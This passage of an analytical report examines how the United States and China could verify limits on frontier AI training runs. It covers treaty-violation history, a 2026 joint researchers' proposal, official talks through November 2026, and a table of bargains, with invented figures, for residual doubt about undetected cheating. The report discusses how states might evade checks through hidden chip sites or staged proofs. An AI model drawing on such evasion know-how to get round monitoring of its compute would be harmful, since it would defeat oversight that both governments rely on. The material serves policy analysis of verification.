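Efforts to punish violations of arms treaties have a mixed record. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated a treaty on missile defence. After six years of American pressure, the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but left the treaty only in 2019, and Russia kept its missiles. For AI, a delay of five or six years would make detection nearly worthless, so the parties would have to agree on the consequences in advance.

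A good record of compliance doesn't necessarily save an agreement. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. An analyst in Beijing could cite the withdrawal to argue that Americans abandon agreements when their government changes, much as Dodge and Hochberg cite Soviet violations.

Much of the disagreement between sceptics and optimists comes from how suspicious they are at the start. Somebody who is 90% sure that China will cheat is still 82% sure after China passes checks that miss half of all cheating, and can sensibly reject the deal. Better ways of finding hidden sites or a political change in the rival country might change that person's mind, but better checks on declared chips would hardly help.

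### A joint proposal from American and Chinese researchers

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international cooperation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include American and Chinese researchers. The paper starts from earlier cooperation between the two countries and discusses how to turn general aims for AI into specific claims that somebody can check. It then describes three approaches to verification that are meant to complement each other. They rely, roughly, on people who examine what a developer does (oversight), on mathematical or cryptographic evidence (proofs), and on the chips and data centres themselves (infrastructure).

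The paper also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. This matters to the analyst because a tool that one side built alone may contain a hidden flaw. If engineers from both countries had designed the tool and tried to break it together, she would have less reason to fear a staged proof, though each side would also learn how the other thinks about cheating.

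The proposal is cautious and concerns shared safety commitments, an easier subject than a secret military run. The authors say some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. The paper is evidence that specialists from the two countries can agree on a common vocabulary, but it commits neither government to anything.

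### What the two governments have said

American leaders have publicly worried about whether China would keep its side of a bargain. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes a 2025 interview in which Vice President Vance was unsure whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. But by early December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed a way for the two countries to check each other's training runs.

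The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames this mainly on staffing, because diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without agencies that understood the models technically and had authority over them. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

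At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they still agreed on the incident channel and scheduled the AI dialogue for November. About a week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported a much less cooperative position from Trump.

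Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, came closest to describing mutual checks in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would show each side how the other tests its models, but it wouldn't let either side test the other's models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

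The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of this promise is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later only of major operations in one interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted at the end of November that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

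The analyst would learn almost nothing about a compute cap from this promise, which restricts how armed forces use a model. A state could keep the promise while training far beyond 10²⁶ FLOP. The promise is also harder to check than a cap, because a satellite can't show whether an officer approved a strike or only watched the software choose the target.

Even if the leaders wanted verification, neither country has an agency ready to negotiate it. Asia Society finds that in both countries, the people with authority are not the ones who know how to evaluate models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models but can't regulate anyone. The agency that looks after American nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models on a top-secret system since April 2024, which is useful experience for running a secure evaluation room. In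 China, several ministries and a technical network are interested in the subject, but no body is clearly responsible for judging the risks of advanced models. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce a mix of technical channels and limited confidence-building measures instead of a single arms-control treaty.

### Bargains the two states might accept

States often accept much less verification than an analyst would like. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a fragile political choice. Such agreements may still be useful if neither side has much to gain by cheating.

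The table continues her example. She starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the rival is cheating, and half of all cheats use a hidden site. Satellite searches and chip records find 30% of hidden sites, and adding visits to military bases raises this to 80%. The last column shows the largest loss from being deceived at which the agreement is still worth relying on, as a multiple of the cost of protection. If protection means building a matching cluster for $1 billion, a multiple of 5.6 means a loss of up to $5.6 billion. All these figures are invented. A leader who expects deception to lead to a decisive military defeat would not accept the agreement in any of these cases.

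| Bargain | What it tells the rival | Doubt that remains | Stakes for which it might be tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises and an incident channel | Whom to call in an emergency | 30%, because a cheat would sign too | Accidents that both sides want to avoid |
| A limit on the largest data centres, checked by satellite | Whether sites as large as Horinger are growing | Little about giant sites, but 30% about a run on 7,900 hidden chips | A race in total computing power, in which one secret run matters little |
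| Advance notice of large runs, with sealed logs at declared sites | When declared runs start and how large they are | 18% that there is an undeclared run | Fear of surprise, if neither side expects a lasting lead |
| A cap, with sealed logs at declared sites | That the declared run stayed under the cap | 18% | A useful but not decisive model: losses up to 5.6 times the cost of protection |
| The same cap, with chip records and satellite searches | Also where most of the chips are | 13% | Losses up to 7.6 times the cost |
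| The same cap, with visits to military bases as well | Also much about the bases and the forces there | 4% | Losses up to 24 times the cost, if the Prover state would accept the exposure |
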